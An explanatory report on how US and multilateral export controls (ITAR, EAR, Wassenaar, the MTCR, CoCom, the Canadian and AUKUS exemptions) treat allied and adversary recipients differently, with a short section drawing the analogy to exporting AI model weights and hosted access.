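# How export controls treat allies and adversaries differently, and what that teaches about access to AI

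## How an export rule can depend on the recipient

Export controls are government rules that restrict the transfer of weapons and other sensitive goods, software and knowledge to foreign recipients. Some bar a transfer to everyone. Others are recipient-based, meaning the same item may go to some recipients but not others. For example, an American firm can often sell Norway a radar that it could not sell to Iran.

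Many export controls cover dual-use items, which are goods, software or know-how with both civilian and military uses. For example, geologists use gravity meters to look for oil and ore, but the readings also help guide missiles.

### Two bodies of law and two supplier regimes

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are binding US law under the Arms Export Control Act and cover the weapons, technical data and military services on the US Munitions List. The Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026) explains that the State Department approves or denies companies' export applications. A company needs that approval unless an exemption applies.

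The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are also binding US law, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the Bureau's *General Prohibitions*, an exporter may go ahead without a licence unless the regulations expressly require one, which is the reverse of the ITAR's default. The usual name for the EAR, the "dual-use" rules, is loose because the regulations also cover purely civilian items and some military ones that do not warrant ITAR control, as the Bureau's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* explains.

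The Wassenaar Arrangement, in operation since 1996, is a group of 42 states that keep common lists of conventional arms and dual-use items and undertake to control exports of everything on them. According to its *About Us* page, this commitment is political, and each state alone decides what it transfers, a principle called national discretion.

The G7 countries formed the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987, and it now has 35 partners. It sets common guidelines for exports of missiles, drones and the technology behind them. It too is a political commitment, and it describes itself as an informal understanding with no legally binding obligations.

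Wassenaar and the MTCR are supplier regimes, informal groups of exporting states that agree on common control lists and guidelines. Unlike a law, neither regime penalizes a government that approves an export its partners dislike. The MTCR has no compliance or verification provisions, and NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* notes that Wassenaar has no formal means of enforcement. Companies that break US export law, however, can be fined. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* reports fines of twice the value of the deal or about $374,000 per violation under the dual-use rules, and up to $1.2 million per violation under the arms export law.

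A regime's commitments gain legal force when a member country writes them into its own law. The US Munitions List, for instance, marks items that are also on the MTCR's list with "(MT)". An American firm that exports one of those items without permission breaks US law, whatever the MTCR's own legal status.

### What counts as an export

The US definition of an export covers much more than shipping goods. Carrying an item out of the country in a suitcase is an export, and so is emailing a controlled file to a colleague overseas. The ITAR definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Access Information* (2022) cover know-how under the term "technical data", which includes blueprints, photographs and instructions for making or repairing a weapon. The term excludes general scientific principles taught in schools and universities.

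Services can also be exports. An American instructor who teaches a foreign unit to maintain its helicopters performs a "defense service", which counts as an export even if the class meets in Texas and no parts cross a border. The EAR cover services more narrowly, mainly by restricting US persons' support for weapons proliferation.

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the exporting country. This usually happens in a university laboratory, when a doctoral student from abroad watches a controlled process or reads the source code that runs it. According to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*, the rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to obtain sensitive technical information. The rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or certain protected persons such as refugees.

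The two bodies of US law then differ on which country receives the release. If an engineer was once a Chinese citizen and is now a citizen of Canada alone, showing controlled technology to her is an export to Canada under the EAR, which counts only her most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR it is an export to both Canada and China, because every citizenship she has ever held counts. She can therefore be an acceptable recipient under the EAR and a forbidden one under the ITAR.

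A licence is government permission for a particular export. A manufacturer that wants to sell twenty armoured vehicles to a foreign army must apply for one and wait for a decision. An exemption, called an exception in the EAR, removes the need to apply. The eCFR's *General Policies and Processes* requires a company that sends repair drawings abroad under an ITAR exemption to mark the package with the provision it relies on and keep the certification for five years.

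Retransfer occurs when the army later hands its armoured vehicles to the national police or sells them to a neighbouring state. Both moves need American consent. Both sets of US rules call the cross-border case a "reexport", and the ITAR reserve "retransfer" for a new user or use in the same country. From here on, "retransfer" covers both cases.

A rule based on the recipient must also control retransfer, or an approved buyer could resell the goods to a prohibited one. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) can also cover a foreign-made product that has never entered the United States, if it contains more than a set share of controlled US content or is the direct product of certain US technology or software. An advanced chip made in Asia with American design software can therefore need US permission to be shipped from one foreign country to another.

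### Four questions about a transfer

Exporters sort out their obligations by establishing facts about the deal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* sets them out as questions: What is the item? Where is it going? Who will receive it? What will they do with it? (A fifth, about what else the parties do, catches those who finance or ship goods for a proliferation project.)

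An exporter of the gravity meter first finds it on the Commerce Control List, where it is numbered 6A007 and controlled for three reasons: national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. Each reason corresponds to one or more columns in a table called the Country Chart, which has a row for each destination. If there is an X where the destination's row meets a relevant column, the exporter needs a licence unless an exception is available. If the relevant cells are blank, the list and the chart do not require one. Most of the differences between countries in the EAR come from where these Xs fall. Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria are outside this scheme, and separate embargo provisions apply to them.

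Even when a row is blank, the exporter still has to check the buyer and the use, including for goods that are not on any control list. An ordinary office computer needs no licence for most destinations, but an exporter needs authorisation to send one to a company under an order denying it export privileges or to a prohibited weapons project. The rules treat country and user separately because a buyer in a trusted country may be a front for someone else, and a distrusted country also has legitimate buyers such as hospitals.

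All of this depends on having an identifiable recipient. Once someone has published technology or software for anyone to take, there is no particular buyer to assess, and the EAR mostly no longer apply. The few exceptions include some encryption software and software for producing firearms.

### Grounds for telling recipients apart

The answers to the four questions establish the facts, but not why a government should trust one recipient more than another. In practice, officials rely on several reasons at once.

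A recipient's status is the easiest condition to check. The ITAR, for example, list the members of NATO. Status can also count against a country, since ITAR exemptions are generally unavailable for countries on a proscribed list. One kind of status can favor a country while another counts against it. Russia participates in both Wassenaar and the MTCR, but the EAR impose additional requirements on exports to it. Membership of a supplier regime also gives a country little claim to supply. The MTCR's partners have expressly affirmed that membership entitles nobody to another partner's technology.

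Conduct is a better guide to how dangerous a recipient is, but it is harder to judge. Aggression against a neighbour, human rights abuses and past diversion of goods can all weigh against a recipient. The Wassenaar Arrangement aims to keep arms and sensitive dual-use items from military users where a state's behaviour becomes "a cause for serious concern". The State Department may refuse a licence if an earlier end-use check on anyone involved was unfavourable. But the Arms Control Association reports that Wassenaar's members have no consensus on which countries are "states of concern", or on what makes a transfer destabilising. Governments that apply a conduct test separately can therefore reach different conclusions about the same buyer.

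The quality of a recipient's own controls matters because a well-meaning recipient may still be careless. A friendly state with lax customs can be a worse destination than a less friendly one with strict licensing, because goods sent there may soon be re-exported. The Wassenaar Arrangement makes "fully effective export controls" a condition of joining. The United States also runs its own checks, and all exports under the ITAR can be subject to end-use checks through the State Department's Blue Lantern programme.

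Of the grounds for treating recipients differently, stated end use requires the most trust from the exporting government. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) lists six factors that MTCR partners consider before an export, including the aims and capabilities of the recipient's missile and space programmes and an assessment of the end use. If an item could contribute to a system for delivering weapons of mass destruction, the exporting government is also supposed to obtain assurances that the recipient will use it only as stated and will not modify, copy or pass it on without consent. These assurances have some value because a recipient that breaks them can lose its next shipment, but the item would still work equally well for the forbidden purpose. Under the ITAR, therefore, a civilian purpose alone does not take an article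 off the Munitions List, though officials may consider it when they decide on a licence.

US law largely lets officials decide how to weigh the reasons for and against an arms export. The State Department may refuse or revoke a licence whenever it considers this good for world peace, national security or foreign policy, or "otherwise advisable". This discretion lets officials respond to facts that nobody foresaw when drawing up a list. It also makes it hard for a refused buyer to know on which ground officials decided the case.

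### Rules that treat every recipient alike

The MTCR contains a clear example of the alternative. Its guidelines prohibit the export of production facilities for Category I items, its most sensitive class, which includes complete rockets and drones able to carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The ban applies to close allies and enemies alike. Only the first of the four questions matters, so officials don't have to assess anyone's intentions, and a buyer can't gain by posing as a more acceptable one.

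A flat ban on exports has the drawback of refusing harmless buyers as well as dangerous ones. It also isn't equal in every sense, because states that already own the factories it covers keep them.

Neutrally worded rules can also produce unequal results. The MTCR's guidelines do not distinguish between partners and non-partners, and exports of complete Category I systems face a strong presumption of denial whatever the destination. But under the six factors, each government has to consider the recipient's programmes and aims, so two applications for the same item can properly lead to different decisions.

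### Model weights and hosted access

One way to give a user an AI model is to send its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. Because weights are a file, sending them abroad resembles exporting software or technical data. The text of the EAR in August 2026 has a classification number for certain weights, 4E091, which covers foreign-made versions that someone has trained further or compressed. Unlike someone who passes on a crate of rifles, a recipient who passes on a copy of the weights still has the original, so an inspector who visits will find nothing missing. If the developer makes the model open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights, an export rule can no longer treat recipients differently.

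Hosted access, in which customers use a model over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's servers, is closer to a service. The provider can see which account is making a request, refuse some customers and cut off others later, which nobody can do with a file already delivered. Hosted access fits less neatly into definitions based on shipment, transmission and release. Renting computing power from abroad raises a similar difficulty. A US Senate bill, S. 3519, would let the Commerce Department control that kind of remote access by users from China and certain other countries, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*.

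For both weapons and AI, the question is when treating recipients differently reduces danger, and what the drawbacks are. It does little if the excluded party can get the same capability from another supplier, which specialists call foreign availability. It also fails if there is leakage, meaning that the capability reaches an excluded recipient through theft, smuggling, an ally's resale or any other route. Both problems push governments to act together. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023) describes the US Congress's reasoning that coordination with allies leaves fewer alternative sources and avoids putting American exporters at a disadvantage to foreign competitors.

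Export controls can sharply reduce direct trade. The issue brief *Export Controls Beyond Security* credits the European Union's controls with cutting its exports to Russia by 54% from their 2021 level. That figure does not measure how many goods reached Russia through third countries or how much military capability Russia lost.

Export controls can also lead to lost sales, friction with allies and a temptation to use them for purposes other than security. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes US controls shifting from limited, multilateral measures towards broad, unilateral ones, and the Stockholm research institute SIPRI points to a growing use of export controls for coercion and retaliation. A buyer refused on security grounds may then reasonably suspect a commercial or political motive, and third countries that share the suspicion have less reason to help enforce the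 refusal.

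## How US arms regulations grade foreign recipients

Under the ITAR, the United States has a policy of refusing arms exports to some countries. For most countries, the State Department decides each licence application individually. Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom get the best treatment, because many American arms exports to them need no licence.

### Countries under a policy of denial

Section 126.1 of the ITAR names the countries that the United States refuses to arm as a matter of policy. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the countries with no listed exceptions include Belarus, Burma, China, Cuba and Iran. Others are under partial denial, such as Iraq, for which officials may still approve non-lethal equipment, as well as lethal equipment that the Iraqi government requires, according to the text FindLaw dates to January 2025. A country can be listed because of a UN embargo,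 support for terrorism or American sanctions.

An American firm needs the State Department's approval even to send a Chinese company a proposal detailed enough for the company to decide whether to buy. Anyone who learns of a proposed or actual sale to a listed country must inform the Department immediately. Even goods approved for a friendly country may not travel on a ship or aircraft that a listed country owns or operates.

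Countries can come off the list. Cambodia came under an American arms embargo in December 2021, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Government Lifts Defense Trade Embargo on Cambodia*. The State Department removed it from the list in November 2025, and officials now consider applications case by case. In its rule, quoted in Thompson Hine's *DDTC Amends ITAR to Remove Arms Embargo on Cambodia* (2025), the Department credits Cambodia's "diligent pursuit of peace and security", including renewed defence cooperation with the United States. Baker McKenzie sees the removal as a strategic shift in American foreign policy. Both explanations may be true, but another listed country would draw different lessons from each about how to get off the list.

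Cyprus is in a more precarious position because a policy of denial applies unless the President certifies at least once a year that certain conditions hold (State Department, 2025). The Department changed its denial provisions again on 18 September 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, so exporters can't safely rely on an old list.

### Case-by-case licensing and review by Congress

For most other countries, an arms exporter applies for a licence and waits. This middle group includes India and many countries with which the United States has good relations.

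In November 2026 the State Department announced that it would aim to decide arms-export applications within 50 days where practicable, down from 60, according to IANS's *US plans faster arms-export approvals, new license route for trusted partners* (2026). It also plans a presumption of approval for certain applications that contain no administrative mistakes.

Some allies get simpler paperwork within the licensing system. An American exporter can seek one comprehensive authorisation for certain commercial projects with NATO members, Australia, Japan or Sweden, instead of applying separately for each step, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026).

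For sales above certain values, the executive branch must also notify Congress before it issues a licence, and Congress can stop the sale by passing a joint resolution of disapproval within a set period. The Arms Export Control Act has long set that period at 15 days for NATO members, Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, and at 30 days for most other countries. Licences for the favoured group can therefore be issued sooner, but Congress has the same power to block those sales.

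### American consent to retransfers

A buyer still needs American consent to retransfer an item after it has become part of something else. In the 1990s, a company in Canada built a mobile radar with American components and planned to send it to Taiwan under a Canadian licence. Because of those components, the export also needed the State Department's approval, which nobody had obtained.

As under the EAR, a product can require US consent even if it contains no American parts. If a British company uses American technical data to make a weapon, the ITAR can restrict where it sells that weapon. This gives the United States a continuing say over some of its allies' exports, which helps keep its technology away from excluded countries. It also means the United States can delay or prevent a sale that the ally's own officials have approved.

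Foreign armed forces can take American equipment on deployment or exercise without new US consent. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Requirements Clarified for Defense Articles* describes a rule under which this does not count as a retransfer, as long as the equipment stays in the possession of the approved force and its user and use do not change.

### The Canadian exemption

Canada's exemption from US arms licensing dates from 1954. *Defense Trade* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, attributes it to the two countries' proximity, close trade and shared interest in defending North America. The exemption now covers many unclassified items. The recipient must be a Canadian federal or provincial authority acting officially, or a person or company registered under Canada's own controls. The State Department must still approve any retransfer, even within Canada.

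Under the exemption, the exporter rather than the government decides whether the item and the recipient qualify, and customs officers may be the only officials who see the shipment before it leaves. At the time of GAO's report, they inspected less than 1% of all exports. Officials also gave conflicting advice. The State Department twice told customs that one exporter's smokeless ammunition powder was exempt, then decided it needed a licence.

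By 1999 American officials had linked 19 investigations and seizures to the exemption. GAO counts three of them as completed diversions. An American defence company sent parts and manuals to its own Canadian factory, which assembled communication systems for Pakistan, although the State Department had previously refused to let such systems go there. A Chinese national used a Canadian company to obtain an infrared camera, shipped it to China and then ordered 400 more. Fifty-eight armoured vehicles that had originally gone to the Canadian armed forces reached Iran through Europe.

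The State Department narrowed the exemption in April 1999. Its *Amendments to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1999) required licences for all firearms on the Munitions List and their ammunition, for missiles and for military communications satellites, among other items. The Department complained that licence-free trade had left it without documents and unable to review significant transactions. The 1999 rule kept the exemption for other unclassified equipment for use in Canada by Canadian citizens, although the Government of Canada's *Key events that shaped the Controlled Goods Program* says that Washington "revoked" it.

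The 19 cases are weaker evidence against the exemption than they appear. Nobody kept a central record of who used it, so we cannot calculate how often it failed. Some of the cases might also have happened under ordinary licensing. The armoured vehicles went first to the Canadian military, which would probably have received a licence, and the problem arose when someone resold them.

The Pakistani case is more damaging because the company used the exemption to supply a buyer that the State Department had already turned down. Exporters also made 23 voluntary disclosures of improper use. In a few, officials concluded they would probably have refused the exporter a licence.

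Canada changed its own controls and so won back most of what it had lost. Before 1999 it did not control everything on the US Munitions List, and a company could export some radiation-hardened microcircuits from Canada without a Canadian licence. Canada brought its list into line with the American one and, in April 2001, began registering the people and companies that handle controlled goods. It also agreed to require American approval before US-controlled items moved within Canada or left it.

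The United States broadened the exemption again on 30 May 2001. It still required licences for items on the MTCR's list, and now also for some military night-vision equipment. GAO advised the State Department to learn from this experience before offering exemptions to other countries. It mainly recommended settling in advance which items both countries would control and who could have access to them, then checking whether the arrangement worked.

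### The AUKUS exemption

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced the AUKUS security partnership in 2021 to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines and jointly develop other advanced military technology. Treaties that took effect in 2012 and 2013 had already exempted some trade with approved British and Australian users. In the defence act for 2024, Congress called for a broader exemption if the President certified the two partners' export controls.

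The law requires a partner's export controls to be "at least comparable" to American ones, covering retransfers and intangible exports such as emailed drawings, as well as physical goods. An ally can fail this test. In April 2024 the State Department updated Congress on Australia and the United Kingdom but did not certify them, according to Harris (2024) in *When will AUKUS allies receive US export control exemptions?* That August it told Congress that both countries qualified, and the exemption took effect on 1 September 2024.

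The exemption covers only transfers to, and activity within, the physical territory of the three countries. An American company can use it to send a part to England, but a British company can't use it to send that part on to Germany. One commenter asked the Department to let the partner countries themselves authorise such onward transfers to NATO and other close allies, but the Department declined.

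Everyone involved in the transfer must also qualify. An American company needs a valid registration with the State Department. British national and Australian federal government departments qualify automatically, but companies and local authorities in those countries must become authorised users. They sign terms binding them to American retransfer rules, and the governments vet them. More than 700 had become authorised users by the end of 2025, according to the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), the final version of the rule.

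Some technology is too sensitive for the AUKUS exemption, even between these partners. The Excluded Technology List includes many classified intelligence and countermeasure systems, as well as missile technology and some submarine know-how. Unlike the Canadian exemption, the AUKUS one can cover classified items that are not on the list.

The submarine exclusion is awkward because AUKUS is built around submarines. A commenter warned that it would disrupt AUKUS work, but the State Department replied that it needed licence reviews, or a separate exemption for work under government agreements, to protect critical technology. Before the exemption took effect, the department did remove an exclusion for software source code and make certain drone flight-control systems eligible, according to its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024).

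The exemption also excludes any transfer whose value is high enough to require notice to Congress under the ordinary rules. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress removed the notification requirement for exempted transfers in its defence act for 2026. But the regulation, *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*, still contained the limit in the eCFR on 10 June 2026.

The final rule, effective 30 December 2025, added a separate exemption for support to the three countries' armed forces. Companies had complained that the territorial condition stopped contractors from supporting those forces overseas. The new exemption lets qualifying parties move equipment for on-site support, or return it afterwards, without a fresh licence. Any company involved must be under contract with the forces and either embedded with or working alongside them. The equipment must have first left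 the United States under a licence or other approval, and the Excluded Technology List and value limit still apply.

### How much trade the exemption covers

The official figures on coverage are limited. Over three months, the State Department checked licence requests for Australia and the United Kingdom against the Excluded Technology List and found that the list ruled out about 18% of them. Some of the other 82% may still have been ineligible because they involved an unlisted company or a transfer above the value limit. The 18% may also overstate the list's effect on total trade if companies had already stopped applying for licences for eligible goods.

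Mondaq's *Export Control Exemptions Facilitate US Defense and Sensitive Technology Trade* estimates more loosely that the exemption covers most commercial defence trade among the three countries. That estimate excludes government-to-government sales, which a State Department official testified in 2023 made up the "vast majority" of US-Australian defence trade. The ITAR do not apply to those sales, so the exemption does not speed them up.

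There is even less information about how often companies use the exemption. The final rule gives the number of authorised users and predicts far fewer licence applications, but it doesn't report the number or value of exempted transfers. In a joint factsheet from August 2026, the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS [and GWEO]* (2026), the Australian and US governments urge industry to use exemptions "rather than defaulting to licence applications", which suggests that some companies were still cautious. A cautious company has reason to keep applying, because a licence gives it a government decision to point to, whereas under an exemption it bears the risk of having misread the rules.

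The State Department plans a "general license" that would pre-approve transfers of certain lower-risk items to close partners. It would be an option between ordinary licensing and a full country exemption. In *US hopes to move soon on defense licensing mechanism for partners*, Brunnstrom (2026) reports that Fleet White, an assistant secretary of state, named South Korea as one possible beneficiary. White said on 3 December 2026 that the administration hoped to move ahead "in the next month or so". He compared the idea to an early stage of the AUKUS exemption.

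### One component and four buyers

Suppose an American manufacturer wants to export an unclassified flight-control unit for a military drone. The unit is on the Munitions List, but the State Department made its type eligible for the AUKUS exemption, and its price is well below the notification limit.

If the buyer is a British authorised user, the manufacturer confirms that the buyer is still on the State Department's list and that nothing else about the unit disqualifies it. The manufacturer puts the required export-control statement on the paperwork, ships the unit to Britain and keeps a record. No American official has to approve the sale. The buyer may later pass the unit to an authorised user in Australia without a licence if the same conditions hold, but it needs American consent to send the unit to Poland. The buyer may also need a licence from the British government.

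If the buyer is a British firm that is not an authorised user, the exemption is unavailable, even if an authorised user is also involved in the deal. The manufacturer must then apply for a licence unless another exemption fits. Its application qualifies for faster processing because the destination is the United Kingdom, with a target of 30 days for exports under a government-to-government agreement and 45 days for others. The British firm could also apply to become an authorised user, which would make sense if it expected to buy regularly.

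To sell to an Indian firm, the manufacturer needs an ordinary licence. State Department officials review the firm and its intended use, and may approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse it. India and the United States agreed in February 2025 to review their arms-transfer rules, but the Department did not name India when it announced the general licence. IANS also quotes the Department as saying that the general licence would cover transfers to partner governments, so a private Indian firm might not benefit even if India were included.

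A Chinese firm will almost certainly not get the unit. The manufacturer needs State Department approval to send a detailed sales proposal, and the department's policy is to refuse. Going through the British authorised user would not help, because the AUKUS exemption excludes countries under a policy of denial (law firm DLA Piper, 2026). If the manufacturer learned that the British buyer planned to resell the unit to China, it would have to tell the State Department immediately.

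### Employees with more than one nationality

The ITAR count every citizenship a person holds, so an approved company can still have employees whom the rules treat as unapproved. A Canadian firm with an engineer who is also an Iranian citizen may have to keep her away from American technical data to comply with American law, and risk breaking Canadian law by doing so. A 2026 US order on two AI models also made nationality a test for access.

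This conflict became serious in Canada after the 1999 changes. Employers denied some staff access to American defence items because they were also citizens of a country under a policy of denial, and employees filed human rights complaints in response. The Government of Canada notes that the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people from discrimination based on nationality. Australian defence contractors had a similar problem with state equality laws. In 2003, Boeing's Australian business asked Queensland's Anti-Discrimination Tribunal for an exemption so that it could follow the ITAR. Australian tribunals granted several such requests, usually with conditions.

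Canada began talks with the United States in 2007, and a new American rule, section 126.18, took effect in August 2011. It lets an approved foreign employer share unclassified defence items with dual and third-country nationals on its staff without separate American permission for each employee. The employer can rely on a security clearance from its own government or screen employees for substantive contacts with countries under a policy of denial. Nationality alone no longer rules someone out under the rule. The two governments then exchanged letters in which the United States accepted Canada's improved security checks, and Canada considers the dispute resolved.

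The 2011 rule is fairer to a long-settled immigrant with no remaining ties to her country of birth. It's probably also better for security, since a passport is a poor guide to whether someone will leak a design. But screening for contacts still disadvantages people with family or business links to a listed country, who are often immigrants from it. An employee with regular contacts in China may lose access, even if those contacts are innocent.

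The AUKUS rules went further by covering classified American defence items. Since September 2024, British and Australian citizens who also hold another nationality have been able to receive these items through an approved employer if they have a clearance from the American, British or Australian government at least equivalent to the American SECRET level. This provision applies despite the country bans in section 126.1, so an Australian-Iranian engineer with the right clearance can see classified American designs that her employer could not send to Iran.

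## From the Cold War embargo to the Wassenaar Arrangement

The United States can decide alone whether a Canadian or a Chinese firm may have an American component. But if other countries make a similar component, an American refusal achieves little unless they refuse too. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies dealt with this problem through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which ran a joint embargo against the Soviet bloc and other communist states. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996 and still has shared lists of controlled goods, but its members have no common target.

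### CoCom's lists and veto

By the end, CoCom's 17 members were Australia, Japan and all of NATO except Iceland. Its targets were the Warsaw Pact, China, Vietnam, Albania, Mongolia and North Korea, according to *Multilateral Arms Transfer Restraint* by Lewis, who helped negotiate CoCom's replacement as an American official.

CoCom had separate lists for arms, atomic technology and industrial equipment. Members met in Paris to agree on the technical specifications, and each government then wrote its own version of the lists into national law. The United States put its version of the dual-use controls in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

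A West German company that wanted to sell a listed machine tool to Poland needed permission from its own government. If that government wanted to make an exception to the embargo, every other member had to consent. The United States was the member most likely to object, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006). Because a single objection kept the embargo in place, the rule favoured whichever member wanted the strictest policy.

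CoCom had no founding treaty and no powers of its own, so it depended on its members' laws and officials, which varied considerably in quality. The United States pressed hardest for limits, while France, Britain and West Germany often seemed more concerned with helping their exporters.

Historians and participants disagree about how far the embargo went beyond military needs. Lewis writes that CoCom controlled only the advanced industrial equipment that the Soviet Union needed to match American forces. *Revising export control lists* (Evans 2014) describes CoCom's lists as tools of economic warfare that kept advanced goods in general from communist states. Evans's account, if right, would help explain why allies suspected that some American objections had little to do with security.

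### Why the allies gave up the veto

The Soviet collapse removed CoCom's main target, and its members soon wanted to end it. Germany and France in particular believed the United States had used CoCom to advance American commercial and foreign policy.

The 1991 Gulf War exposed a different weakness in CoCom, which did not apply to Iraq. Iraq had bought $40 billion of foreign arms and easily obtained Western industrial equipment for its weapons programmes, and CoCom's members had never had to consent to those sales.

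In April 1993 Boris Yeltsin asked Bill Clinton to lift CoCom's restrictions on Russia. American officials responded by proposing a new regime that would block sales of arms and sensitive industrial goods to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. They assumed the new regime would keep CoCom's veto. In July, British officials proposed closing CoCom without replacing it, and the Germans agreed. The French objected that this might leave gaps in other controls. When the United States presented a 17-page proposal in Bonn that September, the German chair asked each delegation in turn, and every ally rejected it.

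CoCom's members agreed in November 1993 to close it, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. They kept using its lists in their national controls while they negotiated a successor.

The United States then sought a weaker power called prior review. Governments would tell one another about certain exports in advance, so that partners could object through diplomatic channels. American negotiators narrowed the proposal to a few countries and to "sensitive" goods, then to "very sensitive" ones, but still failed to win agreement. Many governments expected that Washington could pressure them into dropping a sale, but that they could not do the same to Washington.

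They had some reason to think so. The German foreign ministry had refused to let Saudi Arabia buy Leopard tanks, and asked whether the United States would also refuse to sell tanks to the Saudis. The United States answered that its global security commitments gave it a unique responsibility to supply arms despite foreign objections. Lewis, who was on the American side, thinks this lack of reciprocity damaged the American case.

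Russia joined after almost two years of argument. The United States would not accept Russia while it sold arms to Iran, and the Russians asked why American sales to Israel and Saudi Arabia were not equally destabilising. In June 1995 Russia agreed to sign no new arms contracts with Iran. China stayed outside, partly because of its own weapons exports to Iran and Pakistan.

### What Wassenaar members owe one another

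The Wassenaar Arrangement's 33 founding members approved its basic document in July 1996, and the new control lists and information exchange took effect that November. No member can veto another's sale.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exchange information. Twice a year they report their arms deliveries to non-members and their refusals to sell those countries dual-use items. For sensitive dual-use items, they should report a refusal within 60 days. This is partly meant to stop a buyer from building an arsenal through small purchases from suppliers who don't know about one another.

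A member may still sell an item that another member has refused to sell, a practice called undercutting. If a member sells a sensitive dual-use item in a deal essentially identical to one that another member refused in the past three years, it is supposed to notify the other members within 60 days. By then the buyer may already have the goods. In 1999 the United States proposed a ban on undercutting, but Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked it.

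In practice, the early Wassenaar Arrangement had targets, though most members did not want to name them as such. In the founding text, members promise that the arrangement will not "be directed against any state or group of states". The United States had wanted to single out Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, while most of the others preferred a general commitment to security and stability. The American view survived in the conditions for joining, which required a new member to have a "responsible" export policy towards those four countries. American officials also said that every participant already had its own national ban on arms exports to them.

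Because the lists are worded neutrally, countries outside the arrangement can use them too. György Molnár, who heads the arrangement's secretariat, called them "a public good" in an August 2026 speech, *General Debate Statement*. The arrangement holds regular discussions with 45 non-member countries, any of which can copy the lists and apply them to buyers of its own choosing.

### How a neutral list becomes a recipient-based rule

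According to Evans, an export control system is based on the assumption that officials can define the items to be controlled, know whom to keep them from, and control them. Wassenaar's lists define the items, while national law has to identify whom to keep them from and enforce the controls.

The United States, for example, treats China and Germany differently when it controls exports of five-axis machine tools, which can cut complicated shapes such as turbine blades. Wassenaar's dual-use list describes these machines by their number of axes and their precision, without mentioning buyers. The Commerce Department puts a similar description on its own list under the number 2B001 and adds reasons for control, including national security. On the department's Country Chart, the relevant national security column has an X for China and a blank for Germany. An American manufacturer therefore needs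 a licence to send the machine to Shanghai but generally not to Stuttgart.

The EAR also sort countries into groups, and a country can be in more than one. Group A contains members of the supplier regimes and other partners. Group D contains countries of concern, divided into subgroups by type of concern, such as D:1 for national security and D:5 for arms embargoes. Group E contains state sponsors of terrorism and embargoed countries. These groups affect which exceptions an exporter can use and how officials judge an application. For national security items, the general policy is to approve exports to countries outside D:1 unless there is a significant risk that someone will divert the goods to a D:1 country.

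China and North Korea, which were CoCom targets, are both in D:1. Poland was also a target but is now in A:5, the subgroup of closest partners. The American government could reclassify Poland without changing the technical descriptions of controlled goods such as machine tools.

Strategic Trade Authorization, an exception the Commerce Department created in 2011, lets exporters send A:5 countries many items that would otherwise need a licence. The exporter must tell the buyer the item's classification under the EAR, and the buyer must acknowledge in writing the limits on passing it on. Countries in a second subgroup, A:6, which includes Israel, Singapore and Taiwan, qualify for a narrower version of the exception. India moved up to A:5 in 2018 even though it had not joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so the groupings reflect American policy as well as regime membership.

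The European Union uses the same method. It has a common list of controlled items and a separate set of general authorisations, which permit exports of certain items to certain destinations without an individual licence. In May 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, the Commission removed Russia as a destination from those authorisations (European Commission, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, 2026). This made Russia's treatment stricter without requiring a change to the list of items.

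The United States can also restrict exports to particular companies in countries it otherwise trusts. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign firms, institutions and individuals for which exporters need a licence, often even for goods that others in the same country can receive without one. Many entries carry a presumption of denial, which means officials refuse a licence unless the applicant makes a strong case for an exception. In October 2025 the Department added 29 entries, according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025). Nineteen were in China, one was in the United Arab Emirates and nine were in Turkey, which belongs to both NATO and Wassenaar. Three of the 29 were addresses rather than names, which makes it harder for a listed business to reopen under a new name in the same office.

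A listed company can also get around the restrictions through companies it owns. The Department extended the restrictions to certain affiliates of listed companies in 2025, then suspended that change until 9 November 2026. During the suspension, a listed company could therefore regain some access through an unlisted subsidiary, unless another restriction applied.

### Machine tools for China

Wassenaar leaves licensing decisions to national governments, so its members can apply the same control-list entry to the same buyer and reach opposite decisions. Machine tools for China were an early example. In the mid to late 1990s, the United States denied nearly half of its manufacturers' licence applications for Chinese buyers, while European governments approved nearly all of theirs, according to American Machinist's *Wassenaar Failure*.

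The Defense Department would object to selling a Chinese customer a five-axis machine identical to one the customer had bought the year before, because it feared the buyer would divert the extra capacity to military projects. European officials approved as many machines as Chinese customers wanted. On this account, China got the tools it needed anyway, and buyers came to see American manufacturers as unreliable suppliers.

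These percentages come from an industry column that urges readers to lobby Congress and cites no source for them. The two rates may also cover different kinds of machines and buyers, or European companies may have avoided applying when they expected a refusal. The general pattern is better supported than the numbers. Lewis reports that even key supporters of the American position in the Wassenaar talks said bluntly that they would not restrict commercial trade with China. During the talks, Chancellor Helmut Kohl led a large German trade mission to China to promote high-tech exports.

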